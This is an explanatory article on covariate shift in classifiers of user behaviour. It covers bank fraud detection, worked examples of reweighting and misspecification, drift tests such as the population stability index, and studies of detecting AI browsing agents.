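# Covariate shift in classifiers of user behaviour: how it degrades them, and how to detect, correct and retrain

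## What covariate shift is and why data about users changes

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases a predictive model receives, while the relationship between the covariates and the outcome being predicted stays the same. Covariates, also called inputs or features, are the recorded facts from which the model makes its prediction. Banks, lenders and online platforms use classifiers (programs that learn from past examples how to sort new cases into categories) to judge from people's behaviour whether a payment is fraudulent, a borrower will repay or a visitor is a bot. The mix of cases shifts when people change their habits. For example, when customers who used to pay in shops start ordering online, a bank's classifier has to judge a much larger share of online payments than it was trained on. This is covariate shift if each kind of payment is still as risky as before.

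### A bank's fraud classifier

Card fraud is a good running example because researchers have worked with real detection systems and described them in detail. The bank records a row of inputs, X, for every payment. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) lists the usual ones: date and time, amount, how the card and the terminal communicated (contactless, magnetic stripe, manual entry), the kind of authentication, the merchant's category and country, and the cardholder's age, country and credit limit. Many systems add summaries of recent history, such as the number of payments on the card in the past 24 hours. The label, Y, is whether the payment was actually fraudulent or genuine.

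In training, the bank gives a learning algorithm old, labelled payments, and the algorithm fits a function that turns X into a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates P(Y = fraud | X), the probability of fraud given the inputs. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of payments scored 0.3 turn out to be fraud. In deployment, the bank applies the same function to new payments that have no labels yet.

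Payments that score above an alert threshold go to human investigators. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe such a system at the payments company Worldline, which uses 32 inputs and raises 100 alerts a day. That number reflects the investigators' capacity, so the threshold is in effect the day's hundredth-highest score. The investigators contact the cardholders and use what they learn to label the payments. Other labels come late. In the system behind *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), it took a week to ten days for the large majority of defrauded cards to be blocked.

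Only about 0.2% of the payments in Carcillo and colleagues' data are fraudulent, so plain accuracy is useless, because a program that never raised an alert would be right 99.8% of the time. More informative measures are recall, the share of frauds that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. A false alarm is a genuine payment that the classifier flags.

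If 2,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, a classifier that flags 1,600 of the frauds and 1% of the genuine payments raises 9,980 false alarms. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 1,600 out of 11,580, or about 14%. About six in seven alerts therefore waste an investigator's time and bother an honest customer.

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but usually reduces precision. The precision-recall curve plots this trade-off at every threshold. The ROC curve, a common alternative, plots recall against the share of genuine payments flagged. Each of its axes is a proportion within a single class, so the rarity of fraud doesn't affect it, and the classifier above would look very good, with 80% of fraud caught and 1% of genuine payments flagged. Lucas and Jurgovsky found the precision-recall curve harder to score well on, but easier for industrial partners to read. They also discuss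 measuring only the part of the curve where recall is below 0.2, because a team with a fixed number of alerts a day never works at higher recall.

### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and label. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

For the bank, P(X) is the mix of payments and P(Y|X) is the fraud rate for each kind of payment. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, customers might move from shops to websites while the fraud risk of a €60 online grocery order does not change.

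Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose thieves start testing stolen card numbers with small charges at streaming services. A small streaming charge is then no longer almost certain to be genuine, although its inputs look the same as before.

Label shift is defined by splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(X|Y) P(Y) (*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, 2025). P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the typical appearance of a fraud and of a genuine payment, stays fixed. A data breach that doubles the number of stolen cards in circulation would cause label shift, provided the thieves spend as thieves did before. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well. If fraud doubles and keeps its old pattern, the fraud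 rate for every kind of payment roughly doubles.

Covariate shift, for its part, usually moves the overall fraud rate, which is the average of the fraud rates for each kind of payment, weighted by how common each kind is:

P(Y = fraud) = Σₓ P(Y = fraud | x) P(x)

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of remote payments and 0.05% of in-person payments are fraudulent. The remote share of US card payments rose from 31.58% to 40.08% between the first and second quarters of 2020. At those fraud rates, this shift would raise the overall fraud rate from 0.19% to 0.23%, an increase of a fifth, even though neither kind of payment had become riskier. A rising fraud rate is therefore poor evidence that fraudsters have changed their methods. The overall rate stays the same only when payments shift between kinds with the same average risk.

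### What authors mean by "drift"

Papers in this field define the same terms differently, so readers need to check the formula in each one. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call any change in P(X,Y) "concept drift" and class covariate shift as "virtual" drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X). *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) introduces changing purchase habits as "dataset shift or concept drift", as if the terms were interchangeable.

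Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to clear this up in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They found that one published definition of covariate shift requires P(Y|X) to change, which the usual definition rules out. But their own paper is inconsistent about label shift, which they call prior probability shift. The formal definition holds P(X|Y) fixed, while the concluding summary holds P(Y|X) fixed, and Lucas and Jurgovsky print the latter version. If P(Y|X) is fixed, the averaging formula above lets P(Y) change only when P(X) changes, so label shift as defined in the summary is just covariate shift.

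### What changes the inputs

Some changes in user behaviour are routine. Belgian card payments differ recognisably between working days, Sundays and holidays, and the holiday shopping season pushes purchases online every winter. Other changes are too slow to notice from month to month. Debit cards' share of US card payments fell from 68% in 2021 to 64% in 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed: Noncash payments continue to grow* (2026).

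Economic shocks are faster, and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is the best-measured case. *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data* (Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix, 2026) uses records that 13 large US banks file with the Federal Reserve, covering 142 to 247 million credit cards a month. At the trough in April 2020, average spending per active card was 25.7% lower than a year earlier. Official statistics show similar falls of 22.7% in a comparable measure of consumer spending and 19.7% in retail sales.

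The bank records contain only a monthly total for each card, so the 25.7% measures how much less people spent and leaves open what they bought or how they paid. For a classifier that judges single payments, the mix matters more. The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Noncash Payments for 2019 and 2020* supplies it:

| Period | Remote share of US card payments, by number |
|---|---|
| 2019, whole year | 28.47% |
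| 2020, first quarter | 31.58% |
| 2020, second quarter | 40.08% |
| 2020, third quarter | 35.46% |
| 2020, fourth quarter | 37.65% |

The average remote payment also fell, from $96 in 2019 to $86 in 2020, as everyday shop purchases moved online. The Federal Reserve calculates that this is equivalent to adding 8.7 billion remote payments averaging $41, almost the same as the $40 average for payments in person. A fraud classifier that used both amount and channel as inputs would have received many small remote payments, which had been much less common in its training data. Part of the move online reversed within three months, when shops reopened.

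New products bring inputs that barely existed before. Americans made 0.7 billion contactless card payments in 2018, 1.6 billion in 2019 and 3.7 billion in 2020. Contactless was still under 5% of in-person payments in 2020, so a bank training on 2018 data would have had few examples of a payment method whose use grew about fivefold over the next two years.

The set of customers also changes. The number of active cards in Aladangady and colleagues' data varies by more than 100 million even though the 13 banks stay the same, partly because more people took up cards and the banks' portfolios grew. A bank's P(X) can change suddenly when it buys a rival's card business or starts marketing to students, even if no customer changes their habits.

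For lenders, the mismatch often exists from the first day. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approved the loan, so its training data leave out everyone the previous model turned down. Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain that if approval depended only on the recorded inputs, the difference between past borrowers and today's applicants can amount to covariate shift. If approval also depended on an unrecorded factor related to repayment, such as a loan officer's impression at interview, P(Y|X) may differ between the two groups as well.

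Fraudsters are a special source of change because they adapt to the classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues expect such adversaries to change P(X) and P(Y|X) together. They also describe joint changes as rare and, at the time, impossible to correct, which fits poorly with their use of fraud detection as an example.

How much harm these changes do to a classifier depends on where in the space of inputs they fall.

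### Why the inputs alone cannot confirm it

A bank can measure a change in P(X) within hours, since it has the inputs of every payment. Covariate shift also requires P(Y|X) to have stayed the same, and the bank needs labels to check that. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the old labelled data and the new inputs fit either covariate shift or label shift. The classifier's error rate on the new data depends on which shift occurred.

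With the 2020 figures and the invented fraud rates, either covariate shift or label shift could explain the jump in the remote share to 40.08%. Under covariate shift, the jump implies that 0.23% of payments are fraudulent. Under label shift, 82% of frauds and 31% of genuine payments would still be remote, so about 17% of all payments would have to be fraudulent. The channel counts fit both explanations equally well, and people would reject the second only because of what they know about the pandemic and about fraud. Small changes are harder to interpret. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the remote share would fit either an almost unchanged fraud rate or a doubling of fraud, and neither would be absurd.

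In fraud detection, there is particular reason to doubt the assumption that P(Y|X) stays constant. Lucas and Jurgovsky's example of covariate shift is a season in which buying habits change but fraudsters' strategies do not. Taken literally, that is usually concept shift, because P(Y|X) stays constant only if fraud grows in proportion to genuine payments of each kind. The Atlanta Fed's *Quarterly payments data for 2020 reflect pandemic's early impact* (2022) reports that remote card payments rose 18% between the first and second quarters. If honest customers made all the extra payments and the number of frauds stayed the same, a fraud rate of 0.5% would fall to about 0.42%.

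Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat card fraud as a problem in which the inputs determine the label, and they apply the term "covariate shift" only to such problems. But it is at least as natural to say that the theft of a card causes the unusual purchases. In that case, fraud need not change when honest shopping does, so the probability that a given purchase is fraudulent may change.

P(Y|X) can also change because of something the bank does not record. For example, people new to online shopping may fall for fake websites more often than experienced shoppers, and the bank may have no input for experience. If many newcomers arrive in one month, the fraud rate for a €60 online order rises, even though the risk within each group is unchanged. This is concept shift, but it would be covariate shift if experience were one of the inputs. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that a change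 in how common an unrecorded cause is can alter P(Y|X) while the mechanism that produces the label stays the same.

If a kind of payment never occurred in the old data, it has no old fraud rate to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore treats the usual measure of change in P(Y|X) as ill-defined wherever old and new inputs do not overlap. Garg and colleagues include overlap in their statement of the assumption, requiring that every input that occurs in deployment was also possible in training.

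*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a weaker assumption called λ-shift, which lets the probability of each label change within limits set by a number λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 allows no change, and setting it to 1 allows any change. For rare events, even a small λ allows a large relative change. With λ = 0.01, a fraud rate of 0.5% could become anything from just under 0.5% to about 1.5%. Choosing λ still requires outside knowledge or labels from the new period.

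## How a change in inputs makes a classifier less reliable

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so the same payment gets the same score until the bank replaces the classifier. Under covariate shift, the fraud rate for each kind of payment stays the same too. The classifier therefore errs as often as before on any one kind of payment, and only the mix changes. If r(x) is its average error on cases with inputs x, its overall error is

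error = Σₓ r(x) P(x)

A shift does harm when it moves cases towards inputs where r(x) is high, and it lowers the error when it moves them the other way. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show that the error on the new mix equals an average over the old cases in which each case counts w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x) times. This ratio is the importance weight. It follows that

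new error − old error = Cov(w(x), r(x))

where the covariance runs over the old cases. Even a very large shift is harmless if the inputs that became common are no harder for the classifier than the ones that became rare.

The remedy depends on why r(x) is high. Some payments are hard for any classifier to judge. Others are hard only for this one, because its form is too simple or its training data contained few payments like them. The bank's alert threshold and its way of computing inputs can also become unsuitable when the mix of payments changes.

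### More of the hard cases

In a hypothetical example, 80% of the payments in a bank's training data were in-store and 20% online, but the split in deployment is 50:50. The classifier has always misclassified online payments more often than in-store ones.

| | In-store | Online | Old mix (80:20) | New mix (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 1,000 payments | 5 | 20 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Frauds per 10,000 payments | 5 | 50 | 14 | 27.5 |
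| Recall | 80% | 60% | 65.7% | 61.8% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 13.0% | 10.3% | 12.0% |

The false-alarm figures are averages weighted by share of payments: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 under the old mix, and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 under the new one. Recall is averaged over frauds instead. Under the old mix, 10,000 payments include 4 in-store frauds and 10 online frauds. The classifier flags 3.2 and 6 of them, or 65.7%. Under the new mix, the same number of payments includes 2.5 in-store frauds and 25 online frauds, and the classifier flags 2 and 15 of them, or 61.8%.

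Neither segment changed. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that fraudsters had learned to beat the classifier.

Recall falls by only four percentage points because 71% of frauds were already online before the shift, which raises that share to 91%. But missed frauds more than double, from 4.8 to 10.5 per 10,000 payments. Precision improves because online alerts are correct more often than in-store ones.

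If customers went back to the shops and 95% of payments were in-store, false alarms would drop to 5.75 per 1,000 and recall would rise to 73.1%, again with no change to the classifier.

Reweighting the training data so that online payments count for more cannot help if the classifier is already the best possible in each segment. When a thief and a cardholder make purchases with identical recorded inputs, no function of those inputs can separate them. The best available score is the true fraud rate for such purchases, which covariate shift does not change. The bank could lower the threshold for online payments to increase recall, but this would also cause more false alarms.

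Improving the classifier requires new information, such as whether the cardholder has used the delivery address before. Otherwise the bank has to pay for more investigators or ask more online customers to confirm their identity. Reweighting is useful only if the classifier could have done better on online purchases with the information it already had.

### A model too simple for the truth

One reason it might have been better is misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relationship between inputs and label. Shimodaira (2000) analysed how covariate shift affects such models in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The standard illustration is a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) also use it in *When is Importance Weighting Correction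 Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*

Suppose the true fraud rate is 1% for small payments, 2% for medium ones and 5% for large ones, and the model must put its three estimates on a straight line, with equal steps between them. It cannot match all three rates. Training selects the line with the smallest average squared error, so errors on common payment sizes count for more than errors on rare ones.

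| Payment size | Share, old mix | Share, new mix | True fraud rate | Best line for old mix | Best line for new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 10% | 1% | 0.79% | 0.05% |
| Medium | 45% | 45% | 2% | 2.42% | 2.42% |
| Large | 10% | 45% | 5% | 4.05% | 4.79% |

The line for the old mix fits small payments well but underestimates large ones by almost a percentage point. This hardly matters while only one payment in ten is large. On the new mix, the line's root-mean-square error rises from 0.44 to 0.70 percentage points. The best line for the new mix has an error of 0.44 percentage points on that mix.

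Unlike in the in-store and online example, the bank can undo this damage without new labels, by weighting the old payments to resemble the new mix. But the new line predicts a fraud rate of 0.05% for small payments, when the true rate is 1%. If small payments became common again, the bank would have to refit the model.

Shimodaira proved that for a misspecified model, the importance weight w(x) is the optimal weighting as the sample grows. For a correctly specified model, weighting every example equally is optimal, however much the inputs have shifted.

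In the example, a model with a separate parameter for each payment size would estimate each fraud rate only from payments of that size. Adding more small payments would make the estimate for small payments more precise and would not change the estimate for large ones. The model would not have to fit one size less well to fit another better, so the mix of sizes would affect only the precision of each estimate.

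The general argument, which Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets out, compares the true parameters θ* with any other parameters θ. Let p_θ(y|x) be the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to label y. At every input x,

E[log p_θ*(Y|x)] − E[log p_θ(Y|x)] = KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. The true parameters therefore give the highest expected log-probability at every input, and so under any mix of inputs. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, gives estimates that approach θ* as the data grow, provided the old inputs vary enough to determine the parameters. In Tian's example of a correctly specified linear regression, the extra error on the new mix shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

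Ample data is hard to obtain for a fraud model. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a segment with 1% of a million payments might contain only 20 frauds. Shimodaira found that for moderate samples, the best weighting lies between equal weights and full importance weights.

Banks now mostly use flexible models, which can represent far more than straight lines, but Gogolashvili and colleagues show that such models can still be misspecified. They analyse kernel ridge regression, which can fit many kinds of curves depending on a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation that the model allows. If the model can represent the true function exactly, that function is the best approximation, whatever the weighting. Otherwise, the unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the old mix, which may be a poor one for the new mix.

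This might happen in fraud detection if risk jumps at the amount above which a contactless payment needs a PIN. A model restricted to smooth functions would blur the jump, and the location of its errors would depend on which amounts were common in training. More flexible models generally do better, because the closer a model can get to the true relationship at every input, the less its best approximation depends on the mix of training inputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that this agrees with findings that very large models tend to be more robust to covariate shift.

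A model that is too simple can also lose its calibration. Suppose it gives a score of 0.3 to every payment in a group. Half of the payments are in-store, with a true fraud rate of 20%, and half are online, with a rate of 40%. The average rate is 30%, so the model looks well calibrated. If online payments later make up 80% of the group, the average rises to 36%, although neither fraud rate has changed.

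A shift in inputs can also lower a misspecified model's error. If most payments became small, the old line in the table would do better than before, because it fits small payments well. But it could never do better than the best line for the new mix. Besides reweighting, the bank can refit on recent data or use a more flexible model. A more flexible model also protects against the next shift.

### Inputs the model has rarely seen

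Even a flexible model can make poor predictions for inputs that were rare in its training data. Suppose that 2% of payments of some unusual kind are fraudulent and that the training data contain 50 payments of that kind. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is fraudulent, in which case a model that estimated the risk from these payments alone would put it at zero. This mistake does little damage while such payments are rare, but it becomes expensive when they make up a tenth of the traffic.

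If the training data contain no similar payments, the score depends on how the model extrapolates. A decision tree splits the inputs into regions with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is above €200. It gives every payment in a region the same score, so the score stays constant beyond the last split. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add many together, so their scores level off as well.

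A linear model continues its trend indefinitely beyond the training data. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, does this on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the largest payment in the training data was €500, the model gives such payments a fraud probability of 2%, and its log-odds rise by 0.2 for every €100. Within the training data, the probability rises only from about 0.8% for the smallest payments to 2% for the largest. At €5,000, the same formula gives 99.4%. A tree trained on the same data would give the €5,000 payment the score it learned for the highest range of payments, probably near 2%.

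Which model does better depends on the real fraud rate outside the range of the training data. If that rate levels off at 3%, the linear model will block many honest customers who are buying furniture, but if it climbs to 50%, the tree will approve many fraudulent payments. Neither model's score indicates how much data supports it, because a score of 0.02 looks the same whether the training data contained ten thousand similar payments or none.

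New categories cause a similar problem. A linear model with one parameter for each known payment method has no parameter for a new method, so it typically scores the payment as if it belonged to the reference category. A decision tree sends the payment down whichever branches handle payments that match none of the known methods. In both cases, the score depends on how the developers happened to encode the data.

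Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) show how large the loss can be in *FP-Agent*. They built a test website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. On it they recorded 56 students and seven AI browsing agents, programs that operate a web browser for a person. They then trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, to tell the eight classes apart using 50 measures of typing, scrolling and mouse use. When the training data covered all three tasks, the classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here summarised over the classes) was 0.999.

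They then trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. F1 fell to 0.80 when the third task was the forum, 0.74 when it was shopping and 0.63 when it was flight booking.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to interaction patterns that were absent from training, which is a case of thin coverage. There was probably some concept shift too. In the forum task, the agents had instructions to type rather than paste, and only Anthropic's Claude changed its method in response. In the other two tasks, Claude filled in fields without keystrokes, so a classifier trained on those tasks would have learned to associate keystrokes with other agents or with people.

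Adding 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen resolution and installed fonts, kept F1 at 0.93 or higher on every unfamiliar task. Inputs that do not depend on the task are a sensible protection against new tasks, but this result probably overstates their benefit. The locally run agents used a few test machines while the students used their own computers, so these features partly identify the laboratory's equipment. Wang and colleagues caution that people and agents may well share browser fingerprints outside the experiment.

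When the training data has few examples from the new region of inputs, the most direct remedy is to label more cases from that region and train on them. Reweighting helps little because it adds no new examples, and it can't help at all if the old data has none from that region. Until the labels arrive, the bank can send unfamiliar payments to investigators instead of relying on the classifier's score.

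### Thresholds and inputs that assume old habits

A bank sets its alert threshold for a particular mix of payments. In the in-store and online example, the classifier raises 89 alerts per 10,000 payments under the old mix and 142 under the new one. If the investigators only had time for 89 and worked through the alerts in order of arrival, they would reach 63% of the alerts and find about 39% of the frauds, although the classifier flags 61.8% of the frauds. The bank would miss far more frauds because of unreviewed alerts than because of the fall in recall.

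Worldline investigates the 100 highest scores each day, which avoids the queue but lets a change in one segment affect another. If many more online payments get high scores, they push in-store payments out of the top 100, and in-store recall falls even though in-store payments have not changed.

Covariate shift gives no reason to change a threshold based on costs, as long as the scores are accurate probabilities and the costs stay the same. If missing a fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should flag any payment whose fraud probability is above 1/51, or about 2%, whatever P(X) is. If the shift puts more payments above that threshold, the bank may need to hire people to check them.

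Inputs can also depend on old habits. Fraud systems often compare a payment with the cardholder's history, for example by checking whether the card has been used at that merchant before. Suppose 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, and 40% of fraudulent payments but only 2% of genuine ones are at a merchant new to the card. A rule that flags every payment at a new merchant has a precision of 3.9% and raises 208 alerts per 10,000 payments.

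Suppose the shops close and customers try new websites, so that 10% of genuine payments are at new merchants, while the thieves behave as before. The rule still catches 40% of frauds, but it raises 1,006 alerts per 10,000 payments and its precision drops to 0.8%. Strictly speaking, this is concept shift, as is Lucas and Jurgovsky's example of a season when buying habits change.

This kind of shift can also make alerts rarer and more precise, as when customers settle into routines. The damage may also be temporary, since a website is new to a card only once. If a bank retrains on the few weeks of upheaval, the new classifier could treat new merchants as nearly harmless just as they are becoming suspicious again. Moving the threshold is quicker than retraining and easier to reverse. The bank can also shorten the period covered by inputs built from cardholders' histories, so that those inputs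 reflect new habits sooner.

### AI agents as a new kind of visitor

AI agents that browse and shop for people combine several of these problems. An agent works in a real browser and pursues a customer's goals, but it does not move a mouse as a person does. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors trained only on data from people and conventional bots classify these agents.

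Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on 5,000 human and bot samples, then tested them on 1,025 real sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser through the automation tool Playwright. The sessions covered ten tasks, such as filling in forms and logging in. The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. The bot data were synthetic, with features drawn from probability distributions meant to represent three types of bot, from crude scripts to bots that imitate people.

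| Detector | Agent sessions classified as human | Average probability of "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 39.1% | 0.633 |
| SAINT (a transformer network for tabular data) | 34.5% | 0.633 |
| Random forest | 30.0% | 0.548 |
| XGBoost | 0.0% | 0.904 |

The four detectors were trained on the same kinds of people and bots, yet their error rates on agents range from zero to 39.1%. Such variation is expected when coverage is thin, because the result depends on how each model happens to extrapolate. Random forests and XGBoost are both built from trees but got very different results, so using trees was not enough by itself to ensure a low error rate. Choudhary and colleagues attribute XGBoost's success to coincidental clues, such as missing scroll events, and consider it brittle.

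Adding "agent" as a third class removed the errors. F1 for the agent class was 1.000 in all 30 training runs, which covered SAINT, random forest and gradient-boosted trees with ten random seeds each. The runs did not include the perceptron, which had the worst result.

The detector achieved its perfect score by learning to recognise Playwright, the automation tool the agents used. Playwright does not produce the stream of small pointer movements and wheel turns that a physical mouse does, and two features that capture this difference are enough to identify every agent session. All the agent sessions in the study came from one AI model using this one tool, and agents that control the computer by other means might look quite different.

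People solving CAPTCHAs also do not scroll or type, so the detector might have learned to tell the tasks apart. Choudhary and colleagues checked this by removing the features tied to the task, and F1 for agents stayed at 1.000. The check does not rule out that the detector used differences in how the two sets of sessions were recorded. They also describe the 39.1% and 34.5% as independent of the simulated bots. That seems wrong, because the detectors learned the boundary between human and bot from those simulated bots, and other simulations could have moved it.

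Commercial detectors can also fail to block agents. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free bot controls on their test site, and six of the seven agents still completed every task. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The test covers one free product at one point in time, and there is no figure for the product's accuracy before agents appeared.

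### Covariate shift or a missing label?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that detectors misclassify agents because the only labels are "human" and "bot". But XGBoost classified every agent session as a bot using the same two labels. When the researchers added the third class, they also added agent sessions to the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new label from that of the new examples. They acknowledge in a footnote that a binary detector trained with agents labelled as bots would classify them as bots, but they object that a website could then no longer treat agents differently from other bots.

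The diagnosis depends on what the website's owner wants the classifier to detect. If it only has to tell whether a person or a program is operating the browser, an agent is a bot and the correct label already exists. The problem is then covariate shift with poor overlap, because the old data lacked sessions like these. The owner can label some agent sessions as bots and retrain the classifier.

A website that wants to serve agents differently, for example by giving them a simpler page, needs a classifier with a separate class for agents. Reweighting the old human and bot sessions cannot add this class, because none of those sessions belongs to it.

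When a classifier predicts whether a visit is malicious, the labels exist but the relationship between the evidence and the labels has changed, which is called concept shift. A lack of mouse movement used to point strongly to abuse, but it is now also normal for a paying customer's agent. Adding an "agent" class based on signs of automation would not solve this, because a ticket tout can use the same tool as an honest customer's assistant. Bakouch describes this problem at the payments company Stripe in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*. Stripe has introduced a score meant to separate malicious bots from agents that customers have authorised.

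A record of what the customer told the agent to do would help most. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing it. Until the framework is in use, an authorised purchase and an unauthorised one by the same agent can have identical inputs, so even the best possible classifier will get some of them wrong.

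### What is known from real payments

The evidence on how agents affect payment classifiers is mostly opinion. Riskified, which sells fraud detection, warns in *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* that losing data on devices, connections and user behaviour may significantly reduce the accuracy of fraud models, but it gives no measurements. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports a similar warning from a coalition of global banks. Krauss (2026), in *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*, reports that a product manager at Ashley, a furniture retailer, told an industry conference that rule-based detection would not be enough for agent purchases.

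The nearest thing to field data suggests that fraud detection can stay reliable when some inputs disappear. Sadanani's *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* says that signals such as mouse movement, battery level and window size vanish when an agent does the buying. Yet fraud rates have been "near zero" since Stripe launched its agent payment service with several large retailers. Sadanani credits Stripe's records of the same customers and cards at other businesses, which are still available when an agent places the order.

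This is a company's statement about its own product, without the number of payments or a comparison group. The rate might also be low because few thieves have tried the channel yet, and Sadanani advises sellers to start with a small range of simple products. A low fraud rate also does not show that the classifier is accurate, because it could still be raising many false alarms. Sadanani does not report how many genuine agent purchases Stripe declined.

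*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tests fraud detection on synthetic payments. Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, added invented details about agents to the data, such as their spending limits and how far to trust them. Features describing customers' spending behaviour raised the average F1 from 52.1% to 67.5%, and the agent details raised it further to 69.5%. The larger gain came from purchase histories, which a bank would still have if an agent were shopping. The simulation does not measure how much accuracy a classifier trained on human shoppers would lose, and Ogunsusi says the system still needs validation on real payments by agents.

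## Detecting that the inputs have changed

Inputs arrive with every payment, but most labels come a week or more later, so comparing old and new inputs gives the earliest warning of a shift. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference period that represents what the classifier learned from.
2. Take new data from the matching part of the calendar.
3. Test whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution.
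4. Measure the size of the difference, and compare it with a limit set in advance.

The bank usually compares current payments with the training data, to check whether the classifier still receives the kinds of payments it was trained on. It can also compare each week with the one before, which catches sudden changes, such as a software fault that empties a field, but misses slow ones. If the share of payments made remotely rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week, consecutive weeks look alike, but the share rises by about ten points in two years.

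People behave differently at night, at weekends and on holidays, so comparing a Monday only with the Sunday before it would raise a false alarm every week. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, found that false alarms at Meta often came from such expected patterns. Their system stores a summary of each day and compares the new day with several individual past days, including both weekdays and weekends.

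The matching days should come from the training data where possible. If the classifier has never been trained on a December, this December's inputs may look like last December's and still differ from the training data.

### Testing one input at a time

For a numerical input such as the amount, the standard choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, define its statistic as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

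Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z. Suppose 60% of old payments and 70% of new ones are for €50 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other amount. The largest gap, Z, is then 0.10. For two samples of n payments each, Z is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for samples of 100 and 0.06 for samples of 1,000. A gap of 0.10 is therefore significant only in the larger samples. Inputs without a natural order, such as merchant category, can be compared with a chi-squared test on the counts.

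Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which measures the size of a change. The analyst divides the input, or the classifier's score, into categories and computes

PSI = Σ (p_new − p_old) × ln(p_new / p_old)

where p is each category's share of cases. According to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, the index and its customary thresholds go back to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.10 means that no action is necessary, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model.

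Here is the calculation for the move to remote card payments in the United States, using the Federal Reserve's figures:

| Channel | 2019 | Second quarter of 2020 | Difference | ln(new/old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 28.47% | 40.08% | +0.116 | 0.342 | 0.040 |
| In person | 71.53% | 59.92% | −0.116 | −0.177 | 0.021 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.060** |

Under the customary rule for the index, the shift towards remote payments when the pandemic arrived required no action. But if the fraud rate is 0.5% for remote payments and 0.05% for in-person payments (both invented figures), that shift raises the overall fraud rate from 0.18% to 0.23%, an increase of more than a quarter. The index doesn't reflect this increase because it measures only how far the shares moved, not how risky each category is.

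The thresholds also don't depend on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues point out that if nothing has changed, n × PSI for a sample of size n approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. With ten categories, the average PSI is therefore about 9/n from chance alone, or 0.18 for a sample of 50. In their simulations with ten categories and no change, 23.6% of samples of 50 exceeded the threshold for rebuilding the model.

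The paper also reports a simulation of a moderate change, with a true index of 0.1, in which samples of 500 crossed the 0.25 threshold only 0.03% of the time. The paper counts this as a failure to detect the change, but it is less serious than it sounds, because a large sample should give a value near 0.1, and many such samples would still fall in the range that calls for investigation.

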